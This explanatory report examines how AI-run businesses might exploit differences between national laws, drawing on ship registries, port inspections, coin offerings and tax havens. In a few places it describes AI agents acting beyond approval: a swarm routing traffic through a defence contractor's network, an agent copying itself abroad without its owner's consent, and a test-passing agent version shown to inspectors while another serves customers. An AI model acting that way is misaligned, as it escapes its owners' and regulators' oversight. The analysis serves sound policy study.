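# Regulatory arbitrage by AI agents across borders

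## What regulatory arbitrage is and what an AI agent needs in order to move

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs across legal systems so that a more lenient rule applies. Companies and rich individuals have long done this in tax, banking and shipping, usually by placing a company, a contract or an asset in a country whose law suits them. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts outsiders with lighter rules, lower taxes or secrecy.

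AI agents may now be able to make this kind of move too. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its own, for example by buying, selling or signing up for services. An AI-run company is a legal entity in which an AI agent makes the daily decisions, whoever owns it. Such a company may have no factory and few employees to relocate, and customers can reach its services from almost anywhere. Whether a country can still hold the company to local rules depends on what the company would have to move and what it would lose by moving.

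*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) sets out the main ways legal scholars define regulatory arbitrage. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives, described it as transactions designed to cut costs or make profits from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer emphasized the gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. His example is a company that could keep its managers in check at the lowest cost under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though its business is the same either way. Annelise Riles separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels, as when a platform company classes its workers as non-employees. An agent could try either, but only jurisdictional arbitrage takes it across a border.

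Regulatory arbitrage requires moving very little. Before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users, none of whom moved. Apple put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish tax law, and when Irish officials cracked down, it shifted the strategy to Jersey.

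A firm that avoids a rule changes the facts so that the rule no longer covers it, while a firm that evades a rule stays covered and breaks it, usually in secret. A rough test for avoidance is whether the arrangement would still work if the regulator knew every detail. Facebook's arrangement would have passed, since the company published its terms. A company that kept selling a banned service at home through a foreign shell it secretly controlled would fail. Many cases fall in between, and the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for them. The hard ones often depend on how far a country's law reaches beyond its borders.

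### What a state can do about someone abroad

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, calls them jurisdiction to prescribe (make rules that apply to a person or act), to adjudicate (bring someone before a court or tribunal) and to enforce (compel obedience or punish disobedience). Moving abroad affects each power differently.

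A state may make rules about what happens on its territory, what its own nationals do anywhere, and foreign conduct that has, or aims at, a substantial effect at home. American courts have accepted this last ground for over a century. In 1911, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a state may punish someone for acts done outside it if that person intended harm inside it and the state later takes them into custody. Incorporating in Bermuda therefore does not, by itself, put an agent's dealings with French or American customers outside French or American law.

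The power to judge is narrower. An American court can hear a case only if the defendant has "certain minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let American courts hear claims against the carmaker Daimler over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas, because Daimler was not "essentially at home" where it was sued.

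A country can generally enforce its laws only within its own borders. American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even when the court had jurisdiction over the case, and police may not investigate or make arrests in another country without its consent.

A lawsuit in San Francisco shows that a government can have one of the three powers without the others. In 2024 the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. According to heise online's *USA: Lawsuit against 16 deep nude websites*, most of the accused companies were in Estonia, with one in Serbia and others in Britain and the United States, and the operators of several sites could not be identified or located. Chiu responded that victims live in California, which is an argument about whose rules apply. Getting the operators into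 court took longer. Chiu later told the news site Indicator that eight defendants had received the court papers and two of those had settled. The city expected default judgments (rulings against a defendant who never appears) against at least three others, and was still trying to serve one more. A default judgment is worth little against a company with no money or property within the court's reach. Chiu also called on the technology companies that facilitate the trade to do more.

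That appeal points to how extraterritorial enforcement tends to work in practice. Extraterritorial enforcement means making a person or company outside a country obey that country's rules. Officials who cannot reach the operator look for a control point, which is something the operator needs and the officials can withhold.

### Five things an AI-run business needs

An AI-run business needs a legal entity, a model, compute, a way to be paid and customers.

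The legal entity lets the business own property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Today it is normally an ordinary company with people in the formal roles. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed Delaware company type that would give an AI agent its own entity inside a supervised trial scheme. This was still a proposal in November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

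The model is the trained AI system that does the thinking. A business can rent access to one from its developer, who can cut the business off, or download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats it as the one resource every agent needs, since "an AI with no compute cannot even run". Payment means a bank account, a card processor or a cryptocurrency wallet that someone will exchange for ordinary money. The agent also needs customers, which people planning a move most easily forget because nobody has to register them anywhere.

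Each of these five needs can be met in a different country. Brian Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany, described this early, and much more concretely than most later writing, in *Offshore*. He imagines a firm that wants to use a text-generating model with no safeguards to produce election misinformation and sell it to a political party in a neighbouring country. The firm's home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland, in a data centre it leases in Brazil, on training data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. The table compares the scheme with the five needs. Its last column is an inference about what local authorities might do, not part of Nussbaum's account.

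| Need | Place in the example | What authorities there might do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Bermuda | Dissolve the company or disclose its owners |
| Model | Ireland (licensor) | Order the licensor to end the licence |
| Compute | Brazil | Make the data centre end the lease |
| Way to be paid | Guernsey | Freeze the shell company's account |
| Customers | The neighbouring country | Prosecute the party that buys the material |

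Nussbaum compares regulatory arbitrage by AI to money laundering. Money and AI services both move almost instantly and are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigators of either need several governments to cooperate. Lawyers and consultants earn fees by finding gaps in the rules, and governments that want investment have a reason to leave those gaps open. The same is true within countries, where Nussbaum cites Delaware for companies and South Dakota for trusts. Shipowners already register vessels in Panama and Liberia to escape stricter rules, even though ships are enormous and easy to track. Nussbaum reasons that if states struggle with ships, they will struggle more with software. Nussbaum expects governments to deputise large technology firms to police the trade, as they have deputised banks against money laundering, but concedes that this "may not work very well".

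The analogy with money laundering works well for concealment but less well for dependence. Operators build a chain through five countries so that investigators have to request five sets of records. But each of the five governments can then shut off part of the chain, and a business that loses its model or its data centre stops until it finds another. Laundered money has no such running needs. Much then depends on how easily the operator can replace each link, because a state gains less by withholding something that has many substitutes. Nussbaum recognised this in 2023, when the most effective systems were large, expensive and controlled by big firms with reputations to lose, and predicted that models would shrink and spread to less careful organisations.

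### Who chooses the location

An owner, a developer or the agent itself might choose where an AI business sits, and a state has different means against each.

In the familiar case, the owner chooses the jurisdiction. A New Jersey teenager alleges in a lawsuit that a company in the British Virgin Islands is behind ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude images, and that its operators are in Minsk. Indicator judged that the defendants' location is probably the biggest obstacle to the suit, because it makes them hard to serve with papers. The case illustrates how an offshore structure can hinder a lawsuit, but nothing on the public record establishes why the owners picked the British Virgin Islands.

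The developer's choice of country is better documented. Manus, a start-up that makes a general-purpose AI agent, began in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for about $2 billion. The company behind Manus was by then Singaporean, with roots in Beijing-registered entities, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and Meta had promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. In April 2026 China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase anyway and ordered the parties to undo it. By August Manus was telling users that it would soon be independent again, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, and Meta had not contested the order.

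Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Manus may have moved to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and American export controls on advanced chips. Stanciuc likewise stresses foreign capital. Lighter AI safety rules seem to have played no part. The move was still regulatory arbitrage, since American rules are looser for a Singaporean company than for a Chinese one. But moving the legal entity did not end the company's ties to China. Chinese officials noted that it still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and they reportedly barred its two co-founders from leaving China.

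Warnings that developers will leave to escape safety rules are common, but there is little evidence for them. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions, but does not name any developer that has done so.

A brief search found proposals and warnings about agents picking a jurisdiction on their own initiative but no documented case, which is far from showing that none exists. In practice, the line between the owner's choice and the agent's may blur long before an agent does this. An owner who tells an agent to cut costs may get back a plan that includes a company in a haven, and approve it without reading far. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a similar story, in which a user taps "Yes" to a faster internet connection and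 federal investigators arrive months later because a swarm of agents had routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. An agent that could copy itself to hardware abroad would not need its owner's approval to leave, but it would still need someone's computing power there.

It matters who chose the move because penalties work on whoever bears them. An owner can lose money or liberty, and a developer has staff, offices and investors that penalties can affect. If an agent has no identifiable owner, a court may not know what to sanction. Arbel and colleagues propose a special company form that ties each of an agent's legal acts to a human owner and holds assets that a court can seize. They think voluntary adoption would be insufficient, which makes sense if the agents and owners most worth identifying also have the most to gain from a haven.

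### When moving pays

Fleischer's rule for legal planning, as Pollman quotes it, is that it is "perfectly rational" so long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For an agent that may lose customers or face penalties, the rule needs two more terms. Moving pays when

*S > M + L + (p × F)*

where *S* is the compliance cost that the business saves, *M* the cost of moving, *L* the profit it loses from markets that close to it, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* the size of that penalty. All the amounts must cover the same period, so a one-off moving cost has to be spread over the years in which the business expects to benefit.

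In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI-run company makes $10 million a year in profit before compliance costs of $2 million. Moving would remove those compliance costs, but it would cost $0.5 million a year and carry a 5 per cent annual chance of a $10 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $0.5 million a year. In one version, the company keeps all its customers. In the other, its old home country shuts it out, and it loses 60 per cent of its customers and the same share of its pre-compliance profit.

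| Invented figures, $ million a year | Keeps all customers | Loses 60% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (*S*) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of moving (*M*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit lost from closed markets (*L*) | 0 | 6.0 |
| Expected penalty (*p × F*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net result of moving | +1.0 | −5.0 |

On these figures, the company breaks even if it loses 10 per cent of its customers. Fines could also stop a company that keeps all its customers, but the state would have to triple either the yearly odds of a fine, to 15 per cent, or its size, to $30 million, just to bring the gain down to zero. Raising the fine may not help, because the relevant *p* is the chance that the company actually pays, and the relevant *F* cannot exceed what the state can collect. A shell company with an empty account loses no more from a $300 million fine than from a $30 million one. Losing customers,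 by contrast, hurts a company without the state having to collect anything.

Real decisions are messier than the inequality suggests. Pollman asks why there is not more regulatory arbitrage, given the many gaps between the world's laws, and gives two answers that bear on AI. First, a company that games the rules openly can lose the public's tolerance, which makes business more expensive later. Second, laws come in bundles. A firm that moves for one lenient rule may also have to accept the local courts, investors and labour market, and its executives may not want to live there. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists the older constraints that Fleischer identified, including professional and ethical ones, such as some lawyers' refusal to draw up the papers.

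Several of these obstacles would presumably matter less to an AI-run company. It has few staff to recruit and perhaps no executives with children at school, and an obscure shell company has no public reputation to lose, so *M* in the test is small. But being AI-run does not reduce *L*, so any estimate of how many such companies would move depends heavily on access to customers.

### One measured case: coin offerings after 2017

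There is little quantitative evidence on digital businesses that change jurisdiction. One useful case is the cryptocurrency start-ups that raised money in the late 2010s through initial coin offerings, which were sales of digital tokens to buyers around the world. These start-ups needed few local intermediaries and little physical presence, so they resemble an AI-run company more than a bank or a factory does.

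In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in its DAO Report that tokens sold by a "decentralized autonomous organization" (DAO) were securities. The report made no new law, but its reasoning could cover many other offerings, so issuers now had cause to expect enforcement. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, asked whether offerings then shifted to Europe, where there was no comparable intervention and where jurisdictions such as Switzerland, Estonia and Malta offered early guidance or friendly rules.

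They counted offerings in eight world regions each month from January 2014 to December 2021. Their model compares the change in Europe's monthly count after the report with the change elsewhere, controlling for fixed differences between regions and for the worldwide boom and bust. Europe gained about 13.9 offerings a month relative to the other regions, from a starting average of 2.6. Europe's trend had matched the other regions' in the year before the report, and the gap opened immediately after it. When six crypto hubs, including Switzerland, Britain and Malta, are excluded, the gain falls to 5.7 a month.

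The headline figure overstates the effect. Europe already had 109 of the world's 254 offerings before the report, or 43 per cent, so in a general boom it would have gained more offerings than other regions even if nobody had moved. Afterwards it had 1,008 of 2,022, or 50 per cent, which is a real shift but nothing like an exodus. If Europe had grown at the same rate as everywhere else, it would have averaged about 14 offerings a month, but it averaged nearly 19. That is four or five more a month, roughly a third above proportional growth, and one of the study's own alternative models produces about the same proportion.

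It is also unclear whether the movement came from America. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same comparison with North America in place of Europe, they found a small relative rise there (about 1.3 a month). North America could still have lost share if it was growing from a sizeable base, but a flight of American issuers should have been easier to see. European governments may have attracted new projects that would never have been American.

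The study allows for several such readings. It makes no strong causal claim, eight regions is a small sample, and other events in crypto markets and non-American regulation fell in the same period. The study also assigned each project to the place where its legal entity was registered, when that was known, so a team that stayed in California and set up a Swiss entity would count as European. Such a team was still subject to the rules of the countries where it sold its tokens, and some issuers had excluded American buyers as a precaution.

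## How ship registries became lenient and how ports regained control

Shipowners have been choosing among national laws for about a century, so shipping offers a much longer record than coin offerings do. On the high seas, a ship is subject to the law of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners to Panama's register so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened a register to foreigners in the late 1940s, with help from a former American Secretary of State, and competed with Panama for the same owners.

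Critics call such flags "flags of convenience", while the neutral term is "open register". UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes open registers in its *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) as registers that accept foreign-owned ships, have minimal nationality requirements and offer owners some benefits.

### Registering a ship in a country it never visits

Suppose a Greek owner buys a second-hand bulk carrier from Japan and wants the Liberian flag. The owner usually starts by forming a company to hold the ship, often one company per ship, so that creditors of one ship cannot easily seize the others. The company then sends the registry a bill of sale, proof that Japan has struck the ship off its register, proof of insurance and the ship's technical certificates. An American firm in Virginia runs the registry for the Liberian government. If the papers are in order, the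 registry issues a provisional certificate, the crew paints "Monrovia" on the stern, and full registration follows once the remaining documents arrive. The registry has offices in the main shipping centres and a private surveyor checks the ship wherever it is, so neither the ship nor its owner has to go to Liberia.

The registry charges a fee at registration and then an annual tax based on the ship's size, regardless of the ship's profit. It also sells smaller services, such as crew documents and the recording of mortgages. An extra ship costs the registry little, because shipowners pay the surveyors.

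Owners who register ships under lenient flags save mostly on tax and wages. They pay a modest fixed charge instead of the tax their home country might have levied on their profits, and they can hire crews from countries with lower pay, whereas a traditional register might require them to hire its own nationals. Nussbaum adds that these flags also help owners get around safety rules, labour standards and sanctions. Some traditional shipping nations responded by loosening their own terms. Norway and Denmark, for example, opened second, "international" registers that gave owners more freedom in crewing their ships.

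According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia's register held 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry) on 1 January 2026, roughly 18 per cent of a world fleet of 2.5 billion tons. Panama's held 350 million (roughly 14 per cent) and the Marshall Islands' 318 million (roughly 13 per cent). The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan.

### The genuine link

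The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships, but Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, without defining the term. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register, control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, have qualified surveyors inspect them, and investigate serious accidents. A country that sees clear signs of neglect may report them to the flag state, which must then investigate.

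A dispute over a tanker called the *Saiga* tested whether other countries could go further. *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001) describes the ship as having a Cypriot owner, Scottish managers, a Swiss charterer and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In 1997 Guinean officers arrested the ship after it refuelled fishing boats off Guinea, and Guinea convicted its captain of customs offences. Saint Vincent took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. According to Quimbee's *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) (St. Vincent v. Guinea)*, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent.

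The judges rejected this argument in 1999. They held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration. An earlier draft of the rule had made recognition by other states depend on the link, but governments dropped that wording in 1958. The judges also found too little evidence that the link was missing. They upheld the ship's nationality even though its provisional certificate had expired about six weeks before the arrest. A dissenting judge complained that parts of the judgment's reasoning were vague (ITLOS, 1999).

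The *Saiga* was typical of the tribunal's first cases. Tullio Treves, one of its judges, observed that nearly all of them concerned ships that had changed flag at least once and had only modest connections with their flag state.

A separate United Nations treaty (1986) would have set fuller requirements for the link between a ship and its flag state, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. More recently, *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* argues that countries may refuse to recognise flag states that are unwilling, rather than merely unable, to control their ships. This would allow some refusals that the *Saiga* judgment ruled out, and no international court has yet adopted the argument.

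### Inspection in port

A country can enforce its own rules on a foreign ship in its ports, whatever flag the ship flies, because the ship is on its territory. Inspecting and detaining foreign ships in port is called port state control. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) traces it to a 1978 agreement among eight North Sea states. In the same month as that agreement, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European countries signed a broader agreement, the Paris Memorandum, in 1982. It now has 27 active members, and Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. Eight similar agreements cover most other coasts, and the United States runs its own system.

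Port inspectors check ships against international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions. They apply each treaty even to ships whose flag state never joined it, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by picking such a flag.

The Paris members choose which ships to inspect by giving each one a risk profile based on its type, age and flag, the record of the company that manages it, the private body that certified it, and its faults and detentions over the past 36 months. A high-risk ship is likely to be inspected every five or six months, while a low-risk ship may go two or three years without an inspection. On board, the inspector checks certificates and walks round the ship, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. Serious faults lead to detention until the owner repairs them. Detained ships lost an average of 5.6 days in 2025, according to *The Inspection Iceberg*,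 a report by RightShip, which sells ship-vetting services.

The heaviest sanction is a ban from every port in the region, and a first ban lasts at least three months. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the agreement's annual report, lists 45 bans from 2023 to 2025. Members imposed 33 of them after repeated detentions, 11 because a ship failed to go to the repair yard as ordered, and one because a ship left port while under detention.

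The Paris members also publish a ranking of flags, which puts pressure on registries themselves. They compare each flag's detentions over three years with two limits:

*u* = *Np* ± (0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*)))

Here *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is the share of detentions that the members tolerate (7 per cent) and *z* is 1.645, which sets the statistical confidence at 95 per cent. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. The margin around 7 per cent protects small fleets from a run of bad luck. Inspectors boarded Cameroonian ships 138 times and detained 44. Seven per cent would be about 10 detentions, and the margin raises the upper limit to 15.

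| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White below 331 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White below 408 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White below 369 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black above 25 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black above 21 | Black |
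| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black above 15 | Black |

The three largest open registers are all on the white list, though the 7 per cent yardstick is generous. Panama's ships do worse than the regional average of about 4 per cent and still qualify. White-list status matters commercially because only ships under a white-listed flag can count as low-risk, so a registry that loses its place by accepting bad ships makes its good customers wait in port more often.

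Panama seems to have responded to this pressure. After dropping off the white list, it regained its place partly by screening applicants more tightly and checking high-risk ships before they reached Paris ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*. It lost about 5 per cent of its tonnage over the same period. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association of shipowners, also rates the five largest open registers well. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that none has more than one negative mark out of 19. Shipowners are not neutral judges of the flags they use, but the port data are consistent with these ratings.

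### Do inspections improve ships?

The best-known estimate comes from *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008), which used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. Across 874 cases in which inspectors examined the same ship again, they found 63 per cent fewer faults than at the previous inspection.

That figure probably overstates the effect. Inspectors tend to catch a ship when it is in poor condition, so routine repairs would bring some improvement anyway. The comparison also leaves out ships that never came back, including any whose owners responded to a harsh inspection by avoiding Sweden. Those owners matter most to a study of regulatory arbitrage.

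The same researchers later examined 42,071 inspections by 18 Indian Ocean countries from 2002 to 2009 and found more mixed results. When inspectors found faults on a ship, the number had fallen by the next inspection in more than 60 per cent of cases. But the same kinds of fault often recurred on the same ships. A ship with a fire-safety fault at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, and the average chance was 36 per cent. Certificate faults, which cost less to fix than an old hull, were much less persistent.

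It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. Mejia and colleagues credit inspections with a major part in the fall in accidents but do not measure their effect. They explain that others have struggled to measure it because accident records are poor and nobody can observe an accident that a repair prevented. Members of the Tokyo agreement, which covers Asia and the Pacific, regard the effect as proved because casualty rates fell in step with detention rates, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Newer ships and better navigation equipment could have produced the same pattern.

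Inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024. RightShip puts the worldwide rate at 3.6 per cent. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07 per cent around the Black Sea, the highest since that region adopted its current inspection system. These rates do not directly measure the quality of the world's ships, because inspectors deliberately choose risky ships and some inspectors are stricter than others.

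### Insurers and classification societies

Governments leave most of the technical checking to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian company DNV that write engineering rules for ships and survey them. Most flag states also pay or authorise these societies to issue official safety certificates. Insurers usually refuse to cover a ship that has lost its "class", meaning a society's approval, and a tanker needs proof of insurance against oil spills to enter many ports. An owner who wants ordinary customers therefore needs the approval of several private firms, even under the most lenient flag.

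The weakness is that owners pay the societies and can switch to a more lenient one. The Paris members deal with this by ranking the societies too. Over three years, inspectors boarded DNV-certified ships 18,350 times, leading to 26 detentions for which DNV bore some responsibility. For a group of small, unnamed societies, 342 inspections led to 35 such detentions. A certificate from one of the weaker societies counts against the ship in its risk profile, which discourages owners from switching to one.

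### Ships that stay away from strict ports

These controls work on ships that need strict ports and mainstream insurance. The shadow fleet, a loose group of mostly old tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions, operates without either. It had more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026, according to data from the maritime intelligence firm Windward in Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

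A shadow fleet can carry a large share of a country's oil exports. According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), published by the Ukrainian research group KSE Institute, 184 shadow tankers carried about 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels of oil and oil products that Russia exported by sea each day in October 2026. Of these tankers, 93 per cent were more than 15 years old and 42 per cent had Russian insurance. China and India were the main known destinations. Ports in both countries inspect ships for safety, but neither country is obliged to enforce Western sanctions.

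The Paris members warn in their annual report that substandard ships may escape inspection by passing through their coastal waters without calling at a port. In 2025, their inspectors boarded Russian-flagged ships only four times.

Some owners do not use a real registry. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has identified 587 ships flying false flags, up from 529 in April, according to Schuler's (2026) *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*. Fraudsters build websites that imitate a maritime authority and issue forged documents, sometimes in the name of a country with no international register. Windward counted 22 such registries in the second quarter of 2026, and about 90 per cent of the tankers using them were under Western sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance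 of Sanctions*. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* found that 356 of those 529 ships also lacked private oversight because they had no classification society.

A ship that flies a false flag can be boarded more easily. A ship without a valid nationality is stateless, and Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets warships board a vessel on the high seas if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. On 1 December 2026 a European Union naval force used this power to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, and confirmed that it was stateless. The British navy had seized another tanker, the *Smyrtos*, in the English Channel that June on suspicion of flying a false Cameroonian flag.

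Shippers of Russian oil appear to have reacted quickly. By September no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil for two months, according to Windward data in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). But the oil kept moving, because many tankers had switched to the Russian flag. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026) reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 such switches since the start of 2025. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) notes that foreign navies cannot board these ships on the grounds that they are stateless, and that Russian warships have begun to escort some of them.

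The shadow fleet is still a small part of world shipping. Even 2,100 shadow vessels would be about 3 per cent of the around 62,000 ships of more than 1,000 gross tons that UNCTAD counts. Port control seems to work on owners who have a lot of ordinary business to lose. It is weakest against a valuable banned trade whose buyers are subject to different rules.

### What would correspond to a port for an AI agent?

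The history of port control weakens Nussbaum's inference that software will be harder to control than large, trackable ships. Ships were just as large when lenient flags spread, and governments regained some control because ships needed their ports. An agent is far easier to move than a ship, but it may depend just as heavily on customers or suppliers in a strict country.

The harder problem is where to inspect an AI agent. A ship brings its cargo to the customers' country, so officials can inspect it there. An agent can run in one country and serve customers in another. Inspectors could visit the data centre that runs it, but the operator can choose one in a haven, and the regulating country may have nothing physical to inspect. Officials there would have to make remote inspection a condition of market access and rely on the operator to supply what they ask to see.

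As on a ship, an inspector could start with documents that show who operates the agent, which model it runs on, who pays if it causes harm and who can shut it down. The inspector could then give the agent trial tasks, including some that tempt it to break a rule, and compare its records of past transactions with customer complaints or bank statements. The inspector could do this without understanding every calculation inside the model, just as a port inspector can test a fire pump without knowing how to design one.

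Ships are easier to inspect than agents would be, partly because a large ship keeps the same IMO number for life, through every change of name, owner and flag. The 36-month record in its risk profile depends on that permanent number. An operator can give a banned agent a new name and account within minutes. The owner-linked company form that Arbel and colleagues propose could give agents a lasting identity, but only if their operators use it or are forced to.

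A ship also stays much the same after the inspector leaves, whereas an operator could show officials a careful version of an agent and run another for paying customers, or change the model the next day. Inspectors would need continuing access to records, or technical proof that the version they tested is the one in use. Detaining an agent would also be less effective than detaining a ship. A detained ship earns nothing, but an operator who loses one copy of an agent can start another, so the penalty would have to reach the operator or every copy at once.

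Finally, port inspectors work from detailed treaties that cover matters as specific as fire doors, but no worldwide treaty sets comparable technical standards for agents. Even with shared treaties, port inspectors differ in what they find. In the Indian Ocean study, safety and fire equipment made up 31.8 per cent of the faults recorded in Australia and 13.6 per cent of those in India. Inspectors of agents would have vaguer rules and would probably differ more, and operators could then look for the most lenient inspector as well as the most lenient registry.

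If officials did solve these problems, the operators with the most to hide might seek a government's protection, as many tankers did. Pressure on false flags drove those ships to a state willing to escort them. A country that shut out anonymous agents might see some return with a government's backing, and would then have to decide whether blocking them was worth a dispute with that government.

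## How tax havens work and what has reduced their use

Ships eventually have to enter a port, where inspectors can board them, but profits and bank balances never have to pass through a physical checkpoint. Even so, governments have taken away a good part of what tax havens offer since about 2010, in large part by changing rules outside the havens.

Tax havens offer two main services, a low tax rate on profits that multinational companies book there and secrecy about who owns a bank account or a company. An AI-run company might want the low rate if it makes a lot of money, and its owner might want the secrecy to avoid being found.

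### A licence fee on its way to a haven

Suppose a group invents a product in a country that taxes profits at 30 per cent. While the patent still looks cheap, the group sells it to a subsidiary in a haven that taxes profits at 5 per cent. A customer then pays the group's local sales company $100 for the product. The sales company spends $30 on wages and other costs and sends $60 to the haven subsidiary as a fee for using the patent. That leaves $10 of profit at home, on which it pays $3. The haven subsidiary, which may have hardly any staff, reports $60 of profit and also pays $3. The group has paid $6 on profits of $70, instead of the $21 it would have paid without the haven.

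In principle, tax law addresses this by requiring companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, a rule known as the arm's length principle. But nobody else licenses this patent, so a tax inspector has no market price to compare with the fee. Groups can also shift profit by mispricing ordinary goods or by having the haven subsidiary lend to the others at high interest.

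*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) lists algorithms alongside patents and trademarks among the assets that groups move in this way. A trained AI model would suit the arrangement because there are few similar assets to compare it with, and a group can change its legal owner without moving any computers.

### How much profit moves

The economist Gabriel Zucman and the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, produce the most widely quoted estimates of profit shifting. Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion of profit to havens in 2023. That was 34 per cent of all the profits that companies booked outside their home countries, up from 4 per cent in 1975. The shifting cost governments about 8 per cent of their corporate tax revenue. The largest recipients were Ireland ($184 billion), the Netherlands ($164 billion) and Singapore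 ($132 billion), all of which also have substantial real business activity.

The researchers estimate profit shifting by comparing firms' profits with the wages they pay. In 2015, local firms in Ireland made about $50 of profit for every $100 they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms there made about $800. Outside the havens, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. The researchers assume that without profit shifting the two kinds of firm in Ireland would have had the same ratio, so they count the extra $750 for every $100 of wages as shifted. Adding up the excess for every haven gives $616 billion for 2015. As a check, they also total the unusually large payments of royalties, interest and management fees from high-tax countries to havens, which came to a similar $649 billion that year.

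The assumption that foreign firms would otherwise look like local ones is questionable. An American drug factory in Ireland might well earn more per worker than an Irish hotel for reasons unrelated to tax. Gidron and colleagues rely on earlier work in which differences in equipment, industry and research spending could not explain the gap. The ratio is also eight to one, so the basic finding would hold even if the estimate were off by a lot.

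The American accounting scholars Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson raise a different objection in *Double counting accounting* (2020). They argue that influential estimates are too high because American statistics can count the same profit more than once. If a Dutch holding company owns an Irish one, the Irish profit may appear in the figures for both countries. Gidron and colleagues reply that their data, from national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms, do not have this problem. That seems a fair answer for recent years, but their figures before 2015 depend on more assumptions, including one that American companies' share of all shifted profit stayed at about half.

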